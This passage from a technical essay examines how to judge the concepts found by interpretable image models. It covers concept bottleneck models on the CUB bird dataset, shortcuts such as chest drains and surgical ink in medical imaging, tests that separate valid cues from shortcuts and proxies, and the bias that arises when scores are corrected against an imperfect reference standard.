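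This vocabulary suits beginners. *Ignorant Led by the Blind*, a paper by the dataset's makers, describes a system in which non-expert users click on parts of a bird and answer multiple-choice questions, while the computer picks the questions that should identify the bird fastest. Birders' knowledge shaped the questions, but crowdworkers answered them for CUB. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), each label came from one crowdworker who was "not a birding expert", and some workers saw a red belly where others saw a rufous (reddish-brown) one.

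Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjectivity than species names, but they give no error rate. Only one worker provided each label, so we can't calculate interobserver agreement as Carrera and colleagues did for dermoscopy.

The CUB attributes also leave out some useful field marks. They describe wing patterns in general terms such as solid, spotted or striped, and don't include wing bars. A match with a CUB attribute is therefore decent evidence that a concept corresponds to something an ordinary person can see, but weaker evidence that it corresponds to something birders rely on.

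### One set of marks for every bird of a species

When Koh and colleagues made CUB the standard test, they introduced the majority vote within each species to reduce noise in the labels. If workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow was labeled as having black wings. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. They acknowledged that the vote gives wrong labels when a body part is hidden, or when males differ from females or young birds from adults. For the knee X-rays in the same paper, they kept separate labels for each image.

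A bottleneck model trained jointly on marks and species identified 80.1% of the birds and got 96.9% of the marks right. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds.

If a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow from behind and its species label includes a striped breast, a model that reports only what is visible will leave out the stripes, and the benchmark will count this as a mistake. But a model can get all 112 attributes right by recognising the species from its head and back and reporting the marks that go with it, whether or not they are visible.

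Koh and colleagues' joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and got 3.1% of the marks wrong, or about 3.5 of the 112 marks per photograph. A model that only identified the species and looked up that species' marks would produce the same figures if the species it confused differed on about 17 marks. These figures don't show whether the joint model worked this way.

Hidden marks also complicate studies with people. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) asked participants to work with a model that distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. The researchers had to exclude photographs in which the bird faced away or its chest was covered, because nobody could have checked the model's output about those parts.

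Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels and the labels for individual photographs agree about 82% of the time. Hidden parts account for only some of the mismatch. In 64 to 65% of the disagreements, the worker reported a mark labeled absent for the species, as can happen with a female whose plumage differs from that of most birds in the photographs. Keeping only the labels that workers were sure of raised agreement to just 84%. Workers also marked body and tail features on a bird when only its head was visible.

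Even 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because most species lack most marks. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested a model that almost never reported a mark, and it still scored 79.4% against the species labels. They also checked 17 marks in photographs where the species label lists the mark as present, and found that workers had reported it in only 57.5% of them.

Caltech warns that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to pretrain networks. Koh and colleagues' bird models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so its training data may have included some of the test photographs. This is another reason to be careful with species accuracy on this collection.

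### Whether models use the named body part

If a model infers a bird's marks from its species, its score for leg colour need not depend on the legs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this with heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the score for each mark. The heatmap for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the one for leg colour missed the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different marks often had nearly the same heatmap. On a Le Conte's sparrow, for example, the heatmaps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill were similar. Both results rest on example images, so they don't show how often this happens. Margeloiu and colleagues also concede that existing heatmap methods may be poorly suited to the task.

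In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the part of the bird that each mark describes or an unrelated part, and measured how far the model's score for the mark moved on a scale from 0 to 1. The score moved by an average of 0.113 when they covered the relevant part and 0.107 when they covered an unrelated one. A model could still report the colour of a tail that the researchers had blacked out. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095. This clearer difference suggests that the test can at least partly detect whether a model relies on the relevant region.

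Three newer kinds of bottleneck model did no better on the birds. Their scores hardly moved whichever part the researchers covered.

Saralajew and colleagues' model scores each mark from one small patch of the image, so they could locate the evidence more exactly. They checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay near the part of the bird that the mark describes.

| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
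|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |

With species labels, the model mostly used the head, even for marks on the body, wings and tail. This makes sense if the head is the best clue to the species. Labels for each photograph made the model rely more on the body, but it still correctly located only 8% of tail marks and 4% of leg marks.

They also blurred the relevant part and measured the response of a concept embedding model, a common variant that represents each mark by a list of numbers as well as a score. The mark's score fell by only 0.034, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the marks would have had little idea why.

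A bottleneck model is supposed to infer the species from the field marks. If it instead infers a blue tail from the species, the explanation is circular, because the tail is then given as a reason for calling the bird a blue jay. This weakens the defence that birders also infer what they can't see, such as the colour of a blue jay's tail when they recognise the bird from its head. Correcting the tail colour by hand may also have odd effects, since the rest of the model has learned to treat that score as evidence about the species in general.

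### Changing one mark at a time

Blacking out a bird's tail produces a picture unlike any in the training data. Bader and colleagues avoided this by generating realistic images of birds with one mark changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the two pictures wherever these were similar, then let them develop separately. For each combination of species and mark, they made 500 pictures and kept the 50 that an automatic checker scored as most likely to show the new mark. People then removed unreliable combinations, which left 38,400 pictures of 33 species. Human checkers judged 98.9% of the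 labels in a sample correct.

A model that reads marks from the image should report the yellow crown and stop reporting the blue one. The table shows how often each happened for the 17 changed marks that are also among Koh and colleagues' 112. The fifth column averages the previous two. Always answering "no" or guessing at random gives an average of about 50.

| Model | Training labels | New mark reported | Old mark not reported | Average | Accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs |
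|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, joint training | species | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44 | 96.9% |
| Bottleneck, separate training | species | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46 | 96.7% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | photograph | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47 | 86.0% |
| Bottleneck, separate training | photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53 | 85.3% |
| Concept embedding model | species | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66 | 81.3% |
| People | none | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95 | 82.5% |

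The models that did best on ordinary photographs did worst on pictures where the original field mark was gone, and they still reported that mark nearly half the time. People had almost the opposite results, because their 82.5% on ordinary photographs only measures how well the crowdworkers' labels match the majority vote.

The synthetic pictures may have confused the models, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Bader and colleagues used only species that a standard bird classifier had identified perfectly in generated pictures. The gap between the models and people is very large, though the comparison is rough because people chose from a list of options while the models gave a separate yes or no for each mark.

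*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that species-level labels, rather than bottleneck models themselves, may be at fault. The evidence only partly supports this. Labels for each photograph shifted attention from the head to the body in Saralajew and colleagues' test, but in the table they raise the average by only three to seven points. These labels are also noisy. Even with them, nothing in the training photographs forces a model to separate the crown from the species, because real blue jays have blue crowns. Raman and colleagues found that models became less sensitive to irrelevant differences between images when the training data contained more combinations of features, but many combinations don't occur in nature.

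### Discovering bird concepts without labels

Discovery methods do not use these labels. The recent method M-CBM extracts features from a trained classifier with a sparse autoencoder, then uses a multimodal language model to name them. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) instead trains the model that proposes the names.

Their system starts with a vision-language model that writes 16 descriptions of each photograph. A second, fixed model, CLIP, turns each description into a vector **t** and each photograph into a vector **v**. The score of a description *c* of photograph *x* is

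R(*c*, *x*) = log [ exp(**t**·**v**ₓ/τ) / Σ exp(**t**·**v**/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the photographs in a batch and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the score separates good matches from poor ones. "Small bird" scores badly because it fits many photographs, whereas "olive bird with dark wing bars" fits few. The researchers pair high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones, train the first model to prefer the former, and repeat the process ten times. Training used up to 1,300 photographs of living things, with no species names.

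To test the resulting phrases on CUB, they measured how similar each photograph was to each phrase and trained a simple classifier on those similarities. It identified 85.1% of the birds, compared with 74.8% when the phrases came from the untrained model and 82.1% for the best rival method. This shows that the similarities contain a lot of information about species, but not that each one tracks the feature its phrase describes. Lazard and colleagues found that such similarity scores also respond to many related but wrong terms, and Bader and colleagues found that CLIP itself picked out the changed mark in only 39 to 46% of their pictures.

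Xiang and colleagues therefore also asked judges to compare the phrases directly, on 39 pictures that were not a random sample. GPT-5.6-Sol preferred the trained model's list to the untrained model's in 67 of 78 comparisons, and ten volunteers preferred it 96% of the time. In one sample question, which shows a small olive bird, both lists mention wing bars, a green background and a thorny branch. A judge working from the CUB attributes could at best match the wing bars loosely to a striped wing.

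The researchers told the judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to disregard background, lighting and image quality, and told the volunteer judges that "any information about the BACKGROUND is considered low quality". Yet they left the photographs unaltered when training the system, because they did not want to assume in advance which visual differences matter. The training score can therefore rise when a phrase about the branch helps to distinguish the photograph, even though the judges give that phrase no credit.

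### When habitat should count

Birders use a bird's surroundings, such as the branch it is perched on, to help identify it. All About Birds teaches four keys to identification: size and shape, colour pattern, behaviour, and habitat. Experienced birders can use these keys to recognise many species at a glance. The guide also advises keeping a running tally of which birds are likely at a given place and time of year. CUB covers much of size and shape and colour pattern, but leaves out behaviour and habitat.

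Habitat matters most for birds that look alike, and Wah and colleagues note that many sparrows are nearly indistinguishable even to experts. In a hypothetical example, the visible marks favour sparrow A over sparrow B by 3 to 1, but B is 20 times as common in that marsh in that month. The combined odds are 20 to 3 in favour of B, a probability of about 87%, so a birder who went by the marks alone would choose A and usually be wrong.

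Habitat is a valid cue here because the link between the bird and the marsh holds in new photographs from other marshes. It is less dependable for a bird at a garden feeder, in a zoo, or blown off course by a storm. The backgrounds in CUB also reflect where Flickr users like to take pictures, so a model may have learned where people photograph birds as well as where birds live.

Koh and colleagues built a test in which the background is misleading. They cut birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto one randomly chosen type of scene for training, and then changed the scenes for the test. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, compared with 17.5% on the original photographs. The joint bottleneck model's was 48.2%, compared with 19.9%. Because the researchers assigned the scenes at random, the background in this test is a shortcut. The result shows how much a model can come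 to depend on background, but not whether a natural habitat such as a marsh is good evidence for the birds that live there.

Whether to penalise background therefore depends on what the concepts are for. If a unit is called "wing pattern", any response to the marsh is an error, even if the marsh predicts the species well, because users will assume the score measures something about the wing. Attribute swaps and location tests are the right standard for such a unit, and they are much more informative than agreement with the species labels. Ignoring the background is also reasonable when the goal is to describe a bird's appearance or find new field marks, which have to be on the bird.

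If a model uses the branch to identify birds, an explanation that leaves the branch out is incomplete, yet a judge who disregards background will prefer it. In Xiang and colleagues' own work on skin images, the system produced phrases such as "green circular patch", which describe coloured stickers that appear beside harmless lesions in one part of the collection. A judge told to consider only the lesion would have given those phrases no credit, but the researchers used them, along with labels for that part of the collection, to find and remove the affected training images. Before the removal, adding a patch to a picture of a malignant lesion made the classifier call it harmless 74.9% of the time. Afterwards, this fell to 59.9%.

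Using habitat, season and behaviour to identify wild birds should count in a model's favour, provided that researchers test the model in places absent from its training data and include some birds outside their usual habitat. CUB is a poor basis for such a test because its annotations consist of attributes, the locations of body parts and a box around each bird, and don't record where or when the photograph was taken.

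## Telling a valid unlisted cue from a shortcut

Checking whether an unlisted concept is a valid cue or a shortcut can cost more than training the model, because it requires patients from elsewhere and a record of their outcomes. If the check were cheap, researchers could run it on every unlisted concept, credit the discoveries and discard the rest, and most of the dispute over expert lists would disappear.

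An unlisted concept can be any of four things. It may be a valid cue, such as tumour cells beside fat. It may be a valid proxy that people would rather the model did not use, such as age or skin tone, which makes the diagnosis depend on who the patient is. It may be a shortcut, such as surgical ink. Or it may be an artefact of the explanation method, in which case the model either does not use the concept or uses something different from what the concept's name suggests.

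### Chest drains and surgical ink

In a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain shows up on later X-rays and is a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The network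 was therefore worse at detecting collapsed lungs in the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal and patients with a drain are already under care.

Newer networks have the same problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight large pretrained networks on 4,758 X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung. A tube was present in 74% of the collapsed lungs and 11% of the other images, so a rule based only on the tube would have been right 81% of the time. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's activity and looked separately at the smallest quarter of the collapsed lungs. Two of the networks found 97% and 96% of these when a tube was present, but no network did better than guessing when there was none. Retraining the whole network helped, but the highest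 reported detection rate without a tube is 72%. Only 138 of these small collapsed lungs had no tube, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung from the activity of MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This small gap does not show that the model ignores drains, because the researchers divided the images by drain whether or not the lung had collapsed. All the images in each group therefore had the same drain status, and a model that used only the drain would score 0.5 in both groups. The drain labels were also poor. For images without a collapsed lung, they came from another network, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected contained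 a drain despite a label of "no drain".

Surgical ink is the best-known shortcut in dermatology. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with blue or violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how these markings affect a melanoma network that regulators had approved for use in Europe. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that markings beside harmless moles led a network to classify several of them as melanoma, and that it correctly ruled out melanoma much less often.

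Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, found that ink again influenced OpenFlamingo, a model that takes both images and text. They tested the 20,000 most common English words plus dermatology terms as candidate concepts. A separate vision-language model scored each photograph for each concept, and the researchers used those scores to fit a concept activation vector. They then ranked the concepts by their effect on the probability of the answer "malignant".

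Two of the concepts that raised this probability were "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (patches and dots of bleeding under the skin). The photographs that activated them most showed blue and purple ink. To test the effect of ink, Janizek and colleagues drew ink dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin, and the model's malignancy score rose. When they added worked examples to the prompt, the dots still raised the score on dark skin but no longer did on light skin. So a model's reliance on a shortcut can change with the prompt, even though the network stays the same.

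The name "Purpura/Petechiae" evidently came from the dermatological terms the researchers had added. A benchmark that compared only names could therefore have counted the ink as an expert feature and credited the model with it.

### What each test can show

The most important test is whether the cue predicts the outcome itself in data gathered elsewhere. If the label is a doctor's opinion, a model can predict it from signs that a doctor was already worried. For example, Janizek and colleagues found that OpenFlamingo told normal from abnormal chest X-rays using a concept called "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Biopsy results, blood test results and deaths are harder to predict from such signs.

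Diabetes is a useful case because radiologists do not diagnose it from chest X-rays, so any cue a model uses is unlisted. Earlier models had reached an AUC of 0.84 in a mostly white suburban population. In *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, Lagari, Farooq and colleagues (2026) applied them to an ethnically diverse population. The models remained useful for finding people who already had diabetes but were less accurate at predicting who would develop it. The cue therefore does not seem to be specific to the original patients.

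New data are a fair test of a cue only if they differ in whatever might have created the link between the cue and the disease. For example, hospitals everywhere use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a drain on an X-ray will predict a collapsed lung at a new hospital too, even when the diagnosis is confirmed by something other than a radiologist's opinion. The cue fails only in patients who haven't been treated yet. A researcher who changed the country and the scanner but kept the same mixture of treated and untreated patients would wrongly conclude that the cue was valid.

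The relevant difference may also be unrecorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers usually look for systematic failures by splitting their data by recorded attributes, which cannot reveal failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. Clustering the images by the network's own activity can also miss these failures, because training tends to make a network insensitive to nuisance variation.

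A second question is whether the cue **adds to the listed features**. The researcher predicts the outcome from the expert features alone, then adds the cue and measures the improvement. The cue of tumour cells beside fat passed a version of this test, because it predicted survival among tumours of the same depth. The test rules out concepts that restate something on the list. It does not rule out shortcuts such as ink, which would improve the prediction a great deal because no checklist measures it.

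Unreliable ratings can also make a known feature look new. A concept that detected the blue-white veil perfectly would improve on one dermatologist's error-prone veil ratings, and a careless analyst would report it as a new feature. The remedy is to average the ratings of many people before adding the cue.

**Changing the cue alone** shows whether the model uses it, which makes this the best test for artefacts of the explanation method. Janizek and colleagues used simple artificial pictures to show that correlations can mislead an audit. They trained a model on pictures in which one feature, such as a colour or shape, counted strongly against a label, then audited it on pictures in which that feature went with the label. An audit based only on correlations between the feature and the model's answers got the direction of the effect right in 18% of 60 runs. Their own method, which uses the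 model's internal activity, got it right in 92%. It did not work for features defined by position, such as left against right, so it can miss a marker whose effect depends on which corner it is in.

The same test is possible in radiology with *RoentMod*, an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a clear chest X-ray. In tests of existing models, adding one disease often raised the predicted probability of others. Some of this may be reasonable, because different lung diseases can look alike, and some may come from faults in the generated images. The test cannot establish that a cue is valid, because models also respond to shortcuts, as OpenFlamingo does to ink.

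One test is **whether people can learn to see the cue**. The fat and sun-damage cues both passed, at least in part. The test is useful mainly because people who can see a cue can record it in new patients without the model, which separates the cue from any quirk of the network. Looking for the cue also often reveals a shortcut immediately, as when Janizek and colleagues looked at the "tattoo" photographs and saw ink. But being easy to see is no evidence that a cue is valid, since a drain, which is a shortcut, is easier to see than a small collapsed lung. Failing the test is also only weak evidence that a cue is invalid. Nobody has named what the knee X-ray network found, yet the network predicts pain better than the radiologists' grade does.

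The last question is whether a mechanism links the cue to the disease, and especially which way it runs. Sun exposure causes actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is damaged before any doctor looks. Tschandl and colleagues use this argument to say that a network's attention to the background is not necessarily a fault. A drain is also linked to the disease, but it appears in the image because doctors inserted it after the diagnosis. Asking "would this be in the picture if nobody had suspected anything?" rules out drains, ink and heart-monitor leads. It does not rule out differences between scanners or cameras, which are present whether or not anyone suspects disease. People are also good at inventing mechanisms after the fact, so a plausible mechanism should be used to choose which cues to test first, not which ones to accept.

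### An invented example with two hospitals

Suppose a network predicts cancer from mammograms that show a mass, and a discovery method returns two unlisted concepts. One responds to fine grain across the whole image, and the other to a faint band of denser tissue just beyond the edge of the mass. Biopsies show which women have cancer. The table gives the number of women whose mammograms show each cue.

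| Women | Grain, cancer | Grain, no cancer | Band, cancer | Band, no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, all | 148 of 200 (74%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Hospital 2, all | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 176 of 800 (22%) |
| Hospital 1, diagnostic scanner | 144 of 160 (90%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
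| Hospital 1, screening scanner | 4 of 40 (10%) | 65 of 650 (10%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 130 of 650 (20%) |

On the first hospital's data alone, the grain looks like the better discovery, because the odds of cancer are about 8.5 times as high with it as without it, compared with 6 times for the band. At the second hospital, the grain is equally common in women with and without cancer, so its odds ratio is 1. The band's odds ratio falls to 4.3, which is still substantial.

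The grain could have failed to predict cancer at the second hospital because it is a shortcut, or because it is a real change in the tissue that the second hospital's equipment blurs. The last two rows show that it is a shortcut. The first hospital has two scanners, and it sends women with worrying symptoms to the diagnostic one, which produces grainy images. On either scanner taken alone, the grain is no more common in women with cancer than in women without it. It predicted cancer only because the hospital had already sorted the women. The band has the same link with cancer on both scanners.

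The grain would also have passed at the second hospital if that hospital had owned the same two scanners and sorted its patients in the same way. The last two rows depend on the first hospital having recorded which scanner took each image. This kind of confusion has also happened in practice, and *SHORTKIT-ML* lists scanner identity as a documented shortcut for predicting hip fracture.

The band still has to help predict cancer beyond what the BI-RADS terms already predict. Suppose that 500 of the women at the second hospital have none of the suspicious features that BI-RADS lists, and 40 of them have cancer. The band is present in 20 of those 40 and in 92 of the other 460. Among these women, the risk of cancer is 20 in 112 (18%) with the band and 20 in 388 (5%) without it. A radiologist using the BI-RADS list alone would have treated them all alike. This result would make it worth teaching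 radiologists to look for the band and testing their readings in a third group of patients.

### Proxies that predict well and may still be unwelcome

An undesirable proxy can pass all these tests. Age, for instance, predicts many diseases across hospitals, often adds predictive information beyond the listed features, and has an obvious mechanism.

Images contain a surprising amount of such information. The networks in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, and age with an AUC of at least 0.90 in two of three collections. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2026), Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues predicted a patient's type of health insurance from normal X-rays, with an AUC of about 0.70 in one collection and 0.68 in another. Insurance type is a strong indicator of wealth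 in the United States.

It is not clear which features the networks use. The 2020 study had also reached 0.70 for insurance, and its heatmaps concentrated on joints and the edges of bones, which suggested that the network was estimating age. Chen and colleagues tried predicting insurance from age, race and sex together and concluded that these were unlikely to account for the signal. Other possibilities include the effects of poverty on the body, which would be a proxy with a biological basis, and differences in the equipment that poorer patients' hospitals use, which would be a shortcut that correlates with wealth.

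These results show what information can be decoded, but not whether a diagnostic model uses it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age and how fairly it performs across groups, then checking whether the two are correlated. If stronger encoding goes with less fair performance, the model is probably using the attribute in a harmful way. Otherwise, the model may encode the attribute without causing harm.

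An apparent effect of a sensitive attribute can also be an ordinary shortcut. Earlier studies found that models detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that chest drains are not equally common in men and women. When the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant. They attribute much of the original gap to the drains, so training the model to ignore sex would have addressed the wrong problem.

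Whether a model may use a real proxy is a decision about the model's purpose, which further measurement cannot settle. Dermatologists openly consider a patient's age, so a model that also uses age is not obviously at fault, but its use can lead to age being counted twice. Suppose a patient's age doubles the odds of melanoma, and the model's score already reflects this because the model infers age from the skin. A doctor who sees the score and then adjusts for age will double the odds again. Wealth is different, because most people would object to a diagnosis that depended on it even if it made the model slightly more accurate.

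### The contested attributes of skin classifiers

The tests give different results for each of the attributes of surrounding skin that DeGrave and colleagues found to influence skin classifiers.

Brown spots are the best candidate for a valid cue. They are easy to see and may indicate age or a history of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, so they have a plausible link to the disease that does not depend on a doctor's suspicion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* treats the lack of surrounding skin in its close-up photographs as a limitation, because it made sun damage and neighbouring pigmented lesions hard to judge. Specialists may already use this information without having put it on a checklist.

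However, some classifiers treated the spots as evidence for melanoma and others as evidence against it. Either could be reasonable, because older, sun-damaged skin has more melanomas but also more harmless growths that resemble them. But all the classifiers were separating melanomas from the same kinds of lookalike, so some of them must have the direction wrong. We still need a study in which dermatologists grade the spots around lesions from several clinics and compare their grades with the biopsy results, adjusting for age and the listed features. If the spots were still linked to melanoma after these adjustments, they would deserve a place on the list, but if adjusting for age removed the link, they would be a proxy for age.

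Hair is a more doubtful cue. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that it may show where on the body a lesion is. Janizek and colleagues later found a concept labelled "hair" in OpenFlamingo that responded mainly to scalps. The model gave lower malignancy scores to lesions on generated pictures of scalps than to lesions on plain skin, and faces and necks had a similar effect. Dermatologists can legitimately use location, but a model that routinely lowers its estimate for the scalp could miss melanomas there. Because the whole background changed in these pictures, we can't tell whether the hair or the rest of the scalp lowered the scores. Removing only the hair from a picture would separate the two effects.

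Skin grooves may likewise reflect location, age or sun exposure. In one case described by DeGrave and colleagues, the app Scanoma misclassified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Only two of the five classifiers responded much to grooves. This would be expected if grooves were a chance pattern in some training collections, but it could also mean that the other three classifiers failed to learn a valid cue.

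The pink tint is almost certainly a shortcut, since a change of camera settings alone can produce it. Redness of the skin itself looks similar but should be considered separately. A pink rim around a lesion has been associated with both melanoma and harmless, irritated keratoses, so it could be a real but weak sign. A concept called "pink" might respond to either the tint or the redness.

Darker surrounding skin, which raised the malignancy score, is the most troubling of the group because it could reflect either skin tone or dim lighting. If it reflects skin tone, the score should fall rather than rise, because melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin. The effect was strongest in the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on light skin, so it probably learned the association from shadows or from darkening around the edge of the lesion, and then applied it to people with dark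 skin. A classifier that depends on lighting may still treat dark skin differently, because camera makers have tended to tune their colours for light skin.

### How validity depends on where a model is used

A sound mechanism links sun damage to actinic keratosis everywhere, but sun damage around a lesion is a weaker cue where it is also common around other lesions. It surrounds every actinic keratosis. If it also surrounds 20% of other lesions at a clinic in northern Europe, finding it multiplies the odds of a keratosis by 1/0.20, or 5. At a clinic in Queensland, where it might surround 80% of other lesions, it multiplies the odds by only 1/0.80, or 1.25. A model that learned the factor of 5 would overdiagnose keratoses in Queensland. Habitat is similarly less useful for identifying a bird when the bird is in a zoo.

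A change of task can matter as much as a change of place. The researchers who regretted using close-up photographs in their melanoma study kept images with surgical markings because every lesion in the study had needed removal and none was harmless. The ink therefore could not reveal the answer as it does when a network sorts moles from melanomas, although the researchers acknowledge that doctors might outline thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often. Phone app users photograph their own skin before seeing a doctor, so their pictures will rarely show ink, and a model that relies on it loses one of its main signs of danger.

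The chest drain can be a good cue when a hospital searches its archive for past cases of collapsed lung, for research or billing, because the search is for cases that doctors diagnosed and treated. It doesn't help in the emergency department, where the aim is to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed, because those X-rays show no drain. A researcher who calls an unlisted cue valid therefore has to say for which patients, at which stage of their care, and for what decision.

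## Scoring against a list that is incomplete and unreliable

Suppose a new laboratory test detects an infection in ten patients whom the standard test missed. If researchers use the standard test as the answer key, all ten count as false alarms, and the new test looks less accurate than the standard one even though it is better. Medical statisticians, who have worked on this problem for decades, call the answer key a reference standard. An expert list of diagnostic features is an imperfect reference standard.

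Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, argue that researchers can judge between two tests without a perfect third one. They recommend taking the patients on whom the tests disagree and applying a "fair umpire", which can make mistakes but must separate sick from healthy patients without favouring either test. The umpire can be a later outcome, such as the course of the disease or the response to treatment. Survival was the umpire for tumour cells beside fat, since a patient's death does not depend on whether a pathologist or a network noticed the fat.

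Biopsy is a less fair test for skin lesions because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that already look suspicious by the usual criteria. A lesion that only a new concept flags may never be biopsied. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, call the resulting error "verification bias".

A test used to settle disagreements between two others can also share the weaknesses of one of them. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews four studies that checked cases where a stomach-infection panel and conventional methods disagreed. Both the panel and the checks used PCR, a technique for detecting genetic material. Where only the panel had found a germ, the checks generally agreed with the panel, as the reviewers had expected. Where only the conventional methods had found one,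 the checks more often agreed with those methods. So the checks did not always favor the panel, but they were not independent of it. The same problem arises if one language model names a network's concepts and then judges whether the names are right.

### The bias in checking only disagreements

Researchers often use a reference test's results on the disputed cases to correct the original score, a practice called discrepancy analysis. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The researchers apply an accurate reference test to only the nine disagreements, and it supports the new test in eight. They then change the older test's eight wrong answers and report agreement on 219 of 220 patients, or 99.5%.

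But both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 patients they agreed about, and nobody checked those. The new test was actually right for 212 patients, or 96.4%. The revision could only raise the score, because it could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. As the FDA points out, even settling disagreements by coin toss would improve apparent agreement. With nine disagreements, it would raise the figure to about 98% on average.

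Checking the disagreements shows which test is right more often, so it is compatible with the advice of Glasziou and colleagues, but it does not show by how much. For that, the FDA recommends also checking a random sample of the agreements and adjusting the estimates accordingly. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say research is still needed on whether such designs remove enough of the bias.

Some studies report figures revised in this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, for example, reports that positive agreement improved to 95.3% after further tests on 62 disagreements, 34 of which remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles disagreements better by reporting the checks beside the original, unrevised figures.

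### Correcting the invented melanoma score

In the invented melanoma example, a dermatologist paired six of 12 returned concepts with six of 10 listed features. Suppose she discovers that two of the four missed features appear in none of the images. No method could have found them, so she removes them from the answer key, and recall rises from 6/10 to 6/8. Experts and data from other clinics then show that two of the six unlisted concepts are valid cues, three are shortcuts and one is an artefact of the discovery method. If she credits the two valid cues, precision rises from 6/12 to 8/12.

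Real collections of unlisted concepts are similarly mixed. *Glyph* (2026) extracted concepts from abdominal CT scans. Some were associated with high risk but had no counterpart in the radiologists' reports, while others responded to tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery.

Each correction is reasonable, but the dermatologist has only looked again where the method lost points. Suppose she examines the six matched concepts just as closely and two fail, because the "veil" concept responds to blue ink and another is an artefact. Each failure lowers both the number of correct concepts and the number of recovered features by one.

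| What the dermatologist has checked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6/12 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Whether the missed features occur in the images | 6/12 = 0.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.60 |
| The unlisted concepts as well | 8/12 = 0.67 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The matched concepts as well | 6/12 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A coin toss for each unlisted concept, matched ones unchecked | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

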